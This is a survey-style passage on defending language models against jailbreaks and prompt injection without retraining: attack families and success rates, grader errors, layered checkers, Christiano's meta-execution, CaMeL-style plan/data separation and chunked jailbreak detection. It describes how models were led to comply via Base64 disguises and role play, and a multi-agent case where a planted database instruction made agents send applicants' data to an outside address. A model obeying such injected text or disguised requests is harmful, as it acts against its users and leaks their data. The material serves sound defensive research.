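# Defending language models against jailbreaks at inference time by splitting tasks and adding a feedback model

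## Jailbreaks, defences without retraining, and how success is measured

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give help that it was safety-trained to refuse. Developers train models such as ChatGPT and Claude on a very large body of text, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse requests for dangerous or abusive help. These refusals have been easier to get around than developers hoped. Users have shared jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT's release, and researchers have kept finding new ones for later models.

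A developer can respond to jailbreaks by retraining the model, or by leaving it unchanged and changing the system around it at inference time, when the trained model answers requests with its weights (the numbers set by training) fixed. Decomposition, one such method, splits a task into subtasks handled in separate steps, often by model calls that don't have access to each other's full input. Feedback adds a second model, or a second call to the same one, whose verdict or comments affect what the user receives. Most of the experiments that established these methods date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still debate why such defences work.

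### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation of why jailbreaks succeed, tracing them to two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. In the paper's definition, an attacker who sees only the chat window has a prompt P that the model would refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ instead, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P.

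Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to do several things that can conflict. For example, a safety-trained model refuses a mild test question in the paper about which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. If the same message also includes an innocent-looking instruction about the style of the reply, the model sometimes answers, because it has also learned to follow such instructions. When the researchers reversed the style instructions in one of their attacks, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answer to any prompt in the set, which suggests that the attack had worked because of the conflict rather than because the message was odd.

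Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. It arises because the text a model first learns from is far broader than the examples in its safety training. One such ability is reading Base64, a scheme for writing computer data as ordinary characters. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it when the researchers encoded it in Base64.

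New attacks based on these two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both failure modes and reports support for the second from compound attacks, which were based on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

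### Families of attack

Four kinds of attack recur in the literature on defences:

- An optimised suffix is a string of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that a search program tunes with the help of a model's weights; the attacker needs those weights or the weights of a stand-in model.
- Role play asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules, and costs the attacker almost nothing.
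- Persuasive rephrasing rewords the request with techniques of human persuasion, usually with a second model doing the writing.
- Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that it then follows against its user's wishes.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. The terms are not always used this way. Luo and Han (2026) note in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

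Some families of attack have lost effectiveness faster than others. Luo and Han ran 19 attacks on the same 100 harmful requests, with a fixed number of tries per request for each family, and counted a request as jailbroken if any try succeeded. In the table below, Vicuna is an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are later commercial models that have since been superseded.

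| Attack | Tries per request | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play (DAN) | 5 | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 15 | 100% | 15% | 2% |
| Persuasive rephrasing (PAP) | 80 | 70% | 41% | 3% |
| Disguise in another format (SeqBreak) | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% |

On the two commercial models, the old role-play prompts succeeded less often than asking directly, probably because developers had trained the models against them. The disguises, which exploit mismatched generalisation, worked best. Stopping role-play prompts from 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a defence works today.

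### Defences that leave the weights alone

"Without retraining" means that the target model, the one that answers the user and needs protecting, keeps its weights. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, uses the same definition. The defender may still train another model. Llama Guard, for instance, is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text. Other defences only write instructions for a general-purpose model, which can work better than using a specially trained one. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) compared ShieldGemma, a specially trained checker, with a prompted checker built on the same base model, and the prompted checker did better across the paper's tests.

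Luo and Han sort defences by the stage at which they act: training, screening the input, modifying the input, intervening inside the model while it generates, refining the output, and screening the output. A checker, a feedback model that only accepts or blocks, belongs to the two screening stages. A critic, which writes comments that a model uses to revise the answer, belongs to refinement. Decomposition does not belong to a single stage, because a defender can split the user's input before the target model receives it or, as in AutoDefense, divide the judgement of a finished answer among several agents.

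Two other defences are simpler. A safety reminder adds a few sentences to the prompt telling the model to be responsible. Random perturbation, best known from SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt, changes characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the resulting answers. The idea is that an optimised suffix depends on its exact characters and breaks when some of them change, while an ordinary request survives a few typing errors. However, a jailbreak written as a persuasive paragraph can survive them too.

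Wang and colleagues tested both parts of that argument on Llama 3 8B. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 13% to 2%, but the average across nine attacks rose from 24% with no defence to 30%. The whole rise came from one attack that spreads its request over several messages, which went from 23% to 89%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tuned their attack against each defence in turn. With no defence, it succeeded on 74% of requests to a Vicuna model. Adding a safety reminder made no measurable difference. Random perturbation reduced the success rate to 65%, and a separate checker reduced it to 3%, though a different style of attack got past the same checker 19% of the time.

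### Attack success rate and the grader

All these percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts that yield an answer scored as harmful by a grader. The grader is a model or rule used only to score answers in experiments, and it is not part of the defence.

Researchers count success over "attack attempts" in different ways. Some average over every try, while others count an attack on a harmful request as successful if any one of many tries succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that if a single try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. The earlier study had reported 31% success with one try per request. With 50 tries per request and a setting that makes the model's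 output more random, the success rate was 83%.

Graders introduce a second distortion. The oldest kind searches for keywords. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message. This method is free and instant, but it counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and an off-topic answer as a success. A model grader, which classifies answers by whether they are harmful, can give the opposite result in both cases. The two kinds of grader can also make the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader both often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare on other models.

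Model graders also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose models, which Gao had only prompted to grade, found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Putting one sentence of refusal in front of a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of these three models' correct verdicts, so a model grader can make the same mistake as a keyword grader.

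A grader's design can improve its accuracy to some extent. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. The best was JADES, which breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other. The first set came from the same project as JADES, which might have raised its score, but the second came from a rival.

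Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels and found that four well-known graders performed close to chance. Their sample was hard because they labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to score. But jailbreak research has to decide exactly these hard cases. In one of their comparisons, the attack that looked strongest became the weakest once they corrected for the grader's false alarms.

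The bias has a simple form. Let *a* be the true rate of success, *h* the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and *w* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate will then be, on average,

*h* × *a* + *w* × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the grader counts 76% of successful attacks (*h*) and 16% of failed ones (*w*) as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, *h* is 90% and *w* is 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, but the difference comes entirely from the grader's errors. A defence that changes the style of a model's answers can also shift the reported rate in this way.

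### False positives and fair comparison

A defence can reduce attack success to zero by refusing everything. Researchers therefore also report the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests or answers that a defence wrongly blocks. Most checkers produce a score and block anything above a threshold that the defender picks. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests and answers. If two checkers have different false positive rates, comparing attack success alone doesn't show which is better, because the gap may come only from their thresholds.

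In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other detectors rejected one and three. The paper attributes the lower numbers to more permissive rules, since Llama Guard also stopped more attacks. To compare detectors fairly, researchers can first set them to the same false positive rate and then measure attack success. McKenzie and colleagues did this by adjusting every pipeline until it refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they concede is too high for most products and favours the defender.

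A defence's false-positive rate is hard to fix because it depends on which harmless prompts are used. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of a collection of general instructions and found that the setting did not carry over to other harmless collections. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors that read a model's internal signals, sets thresholds for 1% and 5% false positives twice, once on curated prompts and once on prompts from real users, and then measures the resulting rate on fresh prompts. Harmless prompts that look dangerous are the hardest test. One defence in the survey by Wang and colleagues blocked 22% of a set of them.

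### The pipeline and the arithmetic of its layers

McKenzie and colleagues describe a protected system as a wrapper around the target. In a slightly simplified notation, let *q* be the query, *m* the target and *r* = *m*(*q*) its answer. An input checker *f* gives the query a score between 0 and 1, and an output checker *g* does the same for the answer. With thresholds *s* and *t*, the user receives

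*r* if *f*(*q*) < *s* and *g*(*r*) < *t*, and a refusal otherwise.

An attack has to get past the input checker, the target model's safety training and the output checker. The grader then scores the answer against the attacker's original request, so a harmless answer to a milder version of the request does not count. Some systems use a checker that reads the query and answer together. McKenzie and colleagues avoided that design in their experiments because a query that fools the input checker might also fool the combined one.

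Their worry applies to every layered defence. Suppose that the target fails on 50 of 100 attacks and that the output checker misses 10% of harmful answers. Suppose also that the checker's developers measured that 10% on 100 harmful answers, one for each attack, whether or not this target would have given them. If the checker's ten misses are unrelated to the target's failures, about five of them fall on the 50 attacks that beat the target, so about 5% of attacks get through. If all ten fall on those 50, 10% get through, and the target's own training has added nothing to the checker's protection. If the developers had measured the 10% only on harmful answers that this target actually gave, the figure would already account for the overlap, and 5% of the 100 attacks would get through.

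Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. If two layers fail on shares *p* and *k* of the same inputs, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

*pk* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*k*(1 − *k*)).

With failure rates of 50% and 10%, the square root is 0.15, so a correlation of one third doubles the leak from 5% to 10%. One third is also the highest correlation possible for these two rates, so a correlation that looks modest can mean that the failures overlap completely.

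Measured overlaps between defences' failures are often large. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, optimised suffixes succeeded against Llama 3 8B 13% of the time, and Llama Guard, checking the input, let 39% of the same attacks pass. If the failures were independent, about 5% of attacks would get past both. The combined system failed on 10%, although with only 100 attacks that is a difference of five cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) has more data, on checkers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. Two model-based checkers each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they missed 5.2%. When Yang paired one of them with a list of fixed text-matching rules, the same calculation predicted about 1.4% and the result was 1.3%. The study did not include attacks adapted to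 the checkers, and an attacker who knew the rules could choose wording that avoids them.

Some of the overlap in what model-based checkers miss arises because certain cases are hard for any checker, not because the checkers share a blind spot. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the overlap to difficulty, depending on the estimation method. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against an undefended model, and the two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair among their seven safeguards exceeded that correlation by an amount they could distinguish from noise.

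Adding layers can also increase the share of harmless requests refused, since any one layer can block a request. Two checkers that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless requests will together stop 10% if their mistakes do not overlap, and less if they do. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, measurements of each layer alone implied that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

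## Splitting the input so that no single step meets the whole attack

Extra layers protect less than expected when every layer reads the same attack and falls for the same trick. An idea that predates language-model jailbreaks is to divide the work so that no single step reads the whole attack. A persuasive paragraph can't influence a model that never sees it, and a hidden instruction does damage only if the model that reads it can also act on it. If each step receives only a fragment, or receives the text without the power to act, the attacker has to find an input that still works despite this separation.

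Alignment researchers first developed this idea as theory, for AI systems that did not exist yet. Security engineers later built a narrower version to defend against prompt injection, and most of the measurements come from their work.

### Security as the difficulty of finding a bad input

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the problem in 2016 and called it security amplification. He assumed that any implementation of human judgement will behave badly on some inputs, such as tricks, threats or very strange inputs, and that a model trained to imitate human judgement inherits these weaknesses. The task is to take a decision-maker A, which might answer in a second, and use many copies of it over a day to build a decision-maker A⁺ that is much harder to attack.

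Christiano preferred to measure a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it fails, rather than by the share of random inputs on which it fails. A system may fail on a huge number of inputs and still be secure in practice if nobody can find one in a feasible amount of time.

He also wanted each round of amplification to multiply this difficulty. He planned to alternate amplification with training, using the group of copies to train a faster model, then building a new group from copies of that model, and so on. Suppose that finding a bad input takes 1,000 attempts at the start. After ten rounds, an attacker would need 11,000 attempts if each round added 1,000, but more than a million if each round doubled the number. The plan requires a reasonably secure A, because splitting can't make a decision-maker secure if it often fails on random inputs. It would also remove only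 the weaknesses that came from the human, not any that the training process introduced.

Running more copies of A on the same input protects against random failures, but not against attacks. If A fails at random once in a million days, the other copies can almost always outvote the one that fails. But if a clever argument turns A against its task, it will turn every copy that reads it. The solution is to give the copies different inputs.

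### Meta-execution

Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to split the input. Questions are passed between agents as messages made up of text and pointers to other messages. An agent handling a message sees the text, with a placeholder such as [x] in place of each pointer. It can then open a pointer, create another agent, send an agent a message and read the reply, or finish with an answer. For example, an agent looking for the smallest item in a list can ask another agent to compare [a] with [b] without looking at either. Some agents open small pieces of the original input, but all the others read only what other agents have written. Agents try not to write anything dangerous, so the attacker also has to work against their efforts.

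Christiano tested the proposal against several imaginary weaknesses, the simplest being a magic phrase. Suppose A fails whenever its input contains the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this, so nobody can filter the phrase out. Meta-execution can interpret a sentence containing the phrase without showing any agent the whole phrase. One agent receives the sentence only as [x] and requests its list of words. Each word goes to a separate copy of A, which reads that word and answers questions about it. Other agents then combine the answers to work out that [x] has the property [y], where [y] means lacking the property [z], and [z] means performing the activity [w].

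The agents could still produce the phrase by accident when they write to each other, so they vary their behaviour randomly. The attacker then has to create a situation where the system itself is likely to produce those exact words, which is probably much harder than typing them. This protects only against unusual phrases. If A failed on a phrase as common as "one more", it would be too insecure to build on.

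An intelligence well above the human level might write an argument that would convince A whether or not it is true. This attack is harder to defend against. Isolating the words doesn't help, because the argument persuades through how its claims fit together, and some agent eventually has to judge that. Christiano suggested showing an agent only the argument's outline, such as "someone concluded [x] from [a] and [b]", and having it ask other agents whether each step holds.

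This can fail in two ways. A single step may pass only because something inside it was unduly persuasive, in which case another round of splitting can break that step down. Or the agent may misjudge whether the outline as a whole should convince anyone. An attacker could then look for an argument that convinces the agent, whose outline also convinces the agent, as does the outline of that outline, and so on. More rounds of splitting would not stop such an argument, so the system would be only as secure as the argument is hard to find. Christiano struggled to construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure it would be wrong to accept an argument that survived so much scrutiny.

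### How far a task can be split

In a later essay, Christiano sketched a proof that this could work. Every question has a complexity *k*. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that successfully attacks agent A, and *k*⁰ the complexity of questions too simple to split. If *k*⁰ is below *k*ᴬ, and splitting always produces simpler questions, then the group can break any question at or above *k*ᴬ into pieces below *k*ᴬ, which are all safe. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one agent.

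The sketch needs a definition of complexity. Let *µ*(*Q*) be the probability that A comes up with question *Q* when asked to pick a question at random, and let *k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*), so that unlikely questions are complex. Half of the time, A picks by taking a random question and then one of its *N* subquestions at random. If a subquestion *Q*′ can arise from the parent questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, then

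*µ*(*Q*′) ≥ (1/2*N*) × [*µ*(*Q*₁) + *µ*(*Q*₂) + …].

It follows that *Q*′ is simpler than any parent that makes up less than 1/(2*N*) of the total in the square brackets. With 16 subquestions per question, this limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. "When did [a] happen?" is a promising subquestion because it doesn't reveal whether its parent was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano was sure that a better definition could be found, but the condition is still a useful summary of the view that splitting protects a system to the extent that the pieces do not reveal the whole.

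The same loss of information makes the system less capable. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, so the translation gets worse if nobody sees the whole sentence. Christiano proposed to keep splitting and accept the loss. The overseer could then answer only a large set of simple questions, and Christiano left open whether enough copies of such an overseer could still solve hard problems. In a note added to his original proposal, he still called the basic approach plausible but wrote that meta-execution could not work on its own.

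A system made of safe pieces may still be unsafe. A commenter on the proposal compared it to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and doubted that the result would necessarily behave well. Christiano's essay gives an example. One agent asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which action is best according to that description. Each question is harmless, but the group has begun to optimise for its own description of the user instead of following the user's instructions.

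Christiano had tried meta-execution himself in a programming project and came away more optimistic, but he reported no measurements.

### Fresh contexts and misleading hints

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) provided early experimental evidence, though its aim was to make a model's written reasoning faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer. The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and compared several ways of working through them.

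In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it first lists subquestions, then answers each one in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. Finally, it reads the original question again with the collected answers. An intermediate method also uses subquestions, but the model writes and answers all of them in one context.

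In one test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with chain of thought, 29.1 points with the intermediate method, and 9.2 points with factored decomposition. Breaking the question into subquestions therefore gave no protection by itself, and the benefit came from answering them without the hint in the prompt. Some effect was bound to remain, because the hint is still in the prompt when the model writes the subquestions and when it gives its final answer.

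On questions without a hint, factored decomposition was less accurate than chain of thought, at 81.8% against 86.0%. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. Subtracting the drops from these figures suggests that, with the wrong hint, factored decomposition would score higher, at about 73% against about 65%.

The study measured faithfulness, not jailbreaks. A polite wrong suggestion is a weak attack, and nobody tuned it to defeat the method. A different bias, in which the right answer to every worked example was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods. The experiment supports the basic mechanism, but only on one model.

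### Separating the plan from untrusted text

An email assistant reads messages from strangers and can also send and delete messages for its user. A prompt injection in an email can therefore make the assistant act with the user's authority. This problem is easier than Christiano's in one respect, because the developer knows in advance which text to distrust and can separate the part of the system that reads it from the rest.

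In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes information between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a name such as $VAR2, and the privileged model can ask the controller to display $VAR2 without reading the summary. These names serve the same purpose as the pointers in meta-execution. Willison allowed the privileged model to read the quarantined model's output only when software can verify it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

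Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes all the protection. He doubted that asking the user to approve every action would work any better, because people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

The design also had a gap, which Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the repair with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

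1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. At this point no model has read the email.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and records that it came from an untrusted source.
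3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program asks for an answer in the form of an email address, which leaves little room for anything else.
4. The interpreter stores the address and marks it as untrusted too, because it derives from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter consults a security policy, a rule about when the program may use this tool. If the address is one that the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

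Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the inbox. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the program has no deletion step. A subtler injection makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In the 2023 design, the message would go to the attacker, because the plan is intact and only the data is wrong. CaMeL's marks and policies are meant to catch this case.

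The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the model that writes the program, because finding an address in an email is an easier task. It could even run on the user's own computer.

CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time, so a long plan may run almost to the end before the interpreter blocks it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between writing the program and running it. The check converts the program into a map of the paths that execution could take, then searches for any that break a rule. One example rule, for a team that responds to cyberattacks, is that no plan may isolate a computer without approval from the incident response staff. If the search finds a path without that approval, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan before any tool runs. The map simplifies loops by assuming that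 they may repeat any number of times, so the check will sometimes reject a safe plan.

### What the separation guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the system's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The main advantage over a checker is that this guarantee does not require any model to recognise an attack. If a checker catches 99% of injections, attackers will search for the remaining 1%, whereas CaMeL's plan stays the same whatever the injected text contains.

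The untrusted data can still influence which part of the plan the system follows. If a program handles urgent messages differently from others, the sender can affect which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, demonstrates such attacks and calls them branch steering. Additional defences did not fully remove the problem.

A second limit appears when the user asks the system to do whatever a document says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a banking agent to make the payment described in a file. An attacker who can change the file can change the payment. Tracking where the data came from does not help much, because the legitimate and malicious instructions come from the same place. The system could refuse all payments based on files, but then it couldn't do what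 the user asked. Garby and colleagues report similar unresolved cases in four independently built systems, including CaMeL, and regard them as a limit of the whole approach.

Harmful text can also reach the user. A summary of a malicious email may contain a convincing lie, and the user may act on it. Willison gave the example of a message that persuades the user to copy private data into an outside website.

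CaMeL's most important limit against jailbreaks is that it treats the user's request as trusted. The privileged model reads the whole request, so the separation offers no protection when a user writes a jailbreak or is tricked into pasting in hostile text. CaMeL is strong evidence that splitting works against prompt injection, where a system can tell trusted text from untrusted text by its source. But a jailbreak usually arrives as one message from one person, with no trusted part to build a plan from.

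The guarantee also depends on the software being correct. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's interpreter fails to track secret or untrusted information, for example when a program reveals something by not taking a branch. The loop that retries after a failure is also untracked, so an attacker who can trigger many retries can extract a secret one bit at a time. Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that its interpreter enforces the tracking.

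### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, contains 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software, along with injections that try to redirect the agent. Two groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with their own systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the full set of tasks, and Garby and colleagues ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times. The table below counts only the attacked runs that finished.

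| CaMeL run | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, no policies | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, with policies | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, with policies | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |

On the banking tasks, with the policies switched off, separating the plan from the data let only five of 622 attacks through. Switching the policies on stopped those five but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The experiment did not include an agent without CaMeL, so some of these attacks might have failed even without its protection. Garby and colleagues also classified the 144 pairings of task and attack and found that in 97 of them, the attack needed a step that no sensible plan for the task would include, which makes this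 an easy test for the separation.

The rival systems completed more tasks than CaMeL. SecureClaw finished 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, against CaMeL's 29. Garby and colleagues' agent finished 36 of 48 with GPT-5.2 by letting the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data before seeing any of that data. Across three models, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Both successful attacks were on the task of paying whatever a file specifies, and the agent blocked them when the researchers removed this permission. Both groups developed competing systems, so they are not neutral judges of CaMeL, and both had to adapt or rerun someone else's code. But they agree that CaMeL's strictest form blocks a large share of legitimate work.

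Much of the performance loss remains even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. Giving each agent its own CaMeL, with no policies, lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data, and sometimes only a tool's result shows that another step is needed. A more capable planner can probably foresee more of these cases. Results for agents that operate a computer are consistent with this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their performance under the design, and attributes success mainly to the planner's reasoning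 ability.

Some security researchers believe that any real protection requires this restriction. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 authors from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, who recommend designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

### When protected agents work together

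The old objection about bureaucracies also applied to CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gives work to two others, one that queries a database and one that sends notifications. Each agent ran its own CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the privileged and the quarantined model. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie, and the researchers had planted a malicious instruction in the database.

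The database agent returned the planted text as untrusted data, and the coordinator treated it as untrusted too. But the coordinator then put the summary into its message instructing the notification agent. The notification agent treats messages from the coordinator like messages from a user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step to its plan. Although every agent followed its own rules, the system sent Julie her summary and also sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

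Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this applies beyond their example. They consider systems in which agents form a hierarchy and call each other as tools, and assume that an agent can pass one tool's result to another. In any such system with more than one agent and at least one tool with untrusted output, there is a user request for which untrusted data can alter the overall plan.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two communication channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering it. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never reads. On a version of AgentDojo adapted to several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion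 rate by another 3.2 points, on top of the 21.6.

The average of 12.9% comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%. Without CaMeL, Claude Fable 5 followed 1.5% of the injections and GPT-5.5 followed none, so the defence could lower the rate on these models only slightly or not at all. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the newer models are immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and adaptive attackers in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model they tried.

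### Labelling untrusted text instead of isolating it

Isolation is expensive, so developers would like a cheaper substitute. Models already learn to give different authority to different kinds of message. OpenAI's published rules, for example, rank the developer's instructions above the user's and give tool results no authority. A developer could therefore wrap untrusted text in a mock tool call, so that the model receives it formatted as a tool result even though no tool has run.

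A small experiment in 2026 tried this on models that grade other models' answers, where the untrusted text is the answer being graded. It covered seven models and three grading tasks: marking school mathematics as right or wrong, scoring answers from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. For each way of arranging the prompt, three attacking models each ran six searches for a text that would get a good grade on any question.

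Wrapping untrusted text in a mock tool call did not generally help, and on the mathematics task it usually made attacks more successful. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, a strong attack (at the 75th percentile of those found) succeeded 97% of the time when the answer was in a mock tool call. The rate was 0% when the answer was in an ordinary user message and the developer's instructions warned the model not to trust it. Adding a warning to the mock tool call reduced the rate only from 97% to 86%. One possible reason is that tool results are usually correct in training, so models learn to believe them regardless of their official ranking. The searches varied a lot, and the warning was not reliable on other models and tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt is best. It does illustrate that a model still reads untrusted text that has been labelled, and can still believe it.

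### Inspecting a jailbreak in pieces

When the user is the attacker, a developer can't separate trusted text from untrusted text, but can still split up the inspection. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (Shavit, 2026) does this with a checker called RLM-JB, which divides the text into parts to inspect. AutoDefense instead divides the task of judging the text.

A root model writes and runs code that cleans up the input and decodes any passages that look encoded. The code then cuts the text into overlapping chunks and sends each chunk to a worker model, which returns a verdict, a confidence level and any suspicious signs. The root model combines these reports. Short chunks make it harder to hide a harmful request in a long, innocent text, where a model reading everything at once might overlook it. Decoding removes some of the disguises that exploit mismatched generalisation.

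The last step does the opposite of meta-execution, in which Christiano wanted to keep an attack in pieces so that it could not take effect. An inspector has to put the pieces back together, because an attacker may have divided a request so that each chunk looks harmless by itself. If RLM-JB only judged each chunk separately, the splitting would help such an attacker.

Shavit tested RLM-JB on 200 harmless prompts and 400 jailbreaks in the style of AutoDAN, an attack that uses evolutionary search to produce readable prompts. With GPT-5.2 as the screening model, RLM-JB detected 98% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 alone detected 59.57% and wrongly flagged 1.67%. With older or cheaper models, RLM-JB detected 97% (GPT-4o) and 92.5% (DeepSeek-V3.2), with fewer false positives in both cases.

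The size of the improvement is uncertain. No whole number of detections out of 400 gives 59.57%, so the comparison run probably used a different and smaller set of prompts. Its figures also conflict, since they include a precision of 100%, which would mean no false positives. Even if the gain is real, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of chunking from that of decoding the text or making more model calls. Another model wrote the harmless prompts, so the false positive rate on real users' requests could differ. Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, reports up to three times the processing time and notes that the test did not include attackers who optimise against the checker. The root model can combine only the pieces it receives, so it may not see all of a request that an attacker spreads over separate conversations.

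## Splitting the safety check into steps done by separate agents

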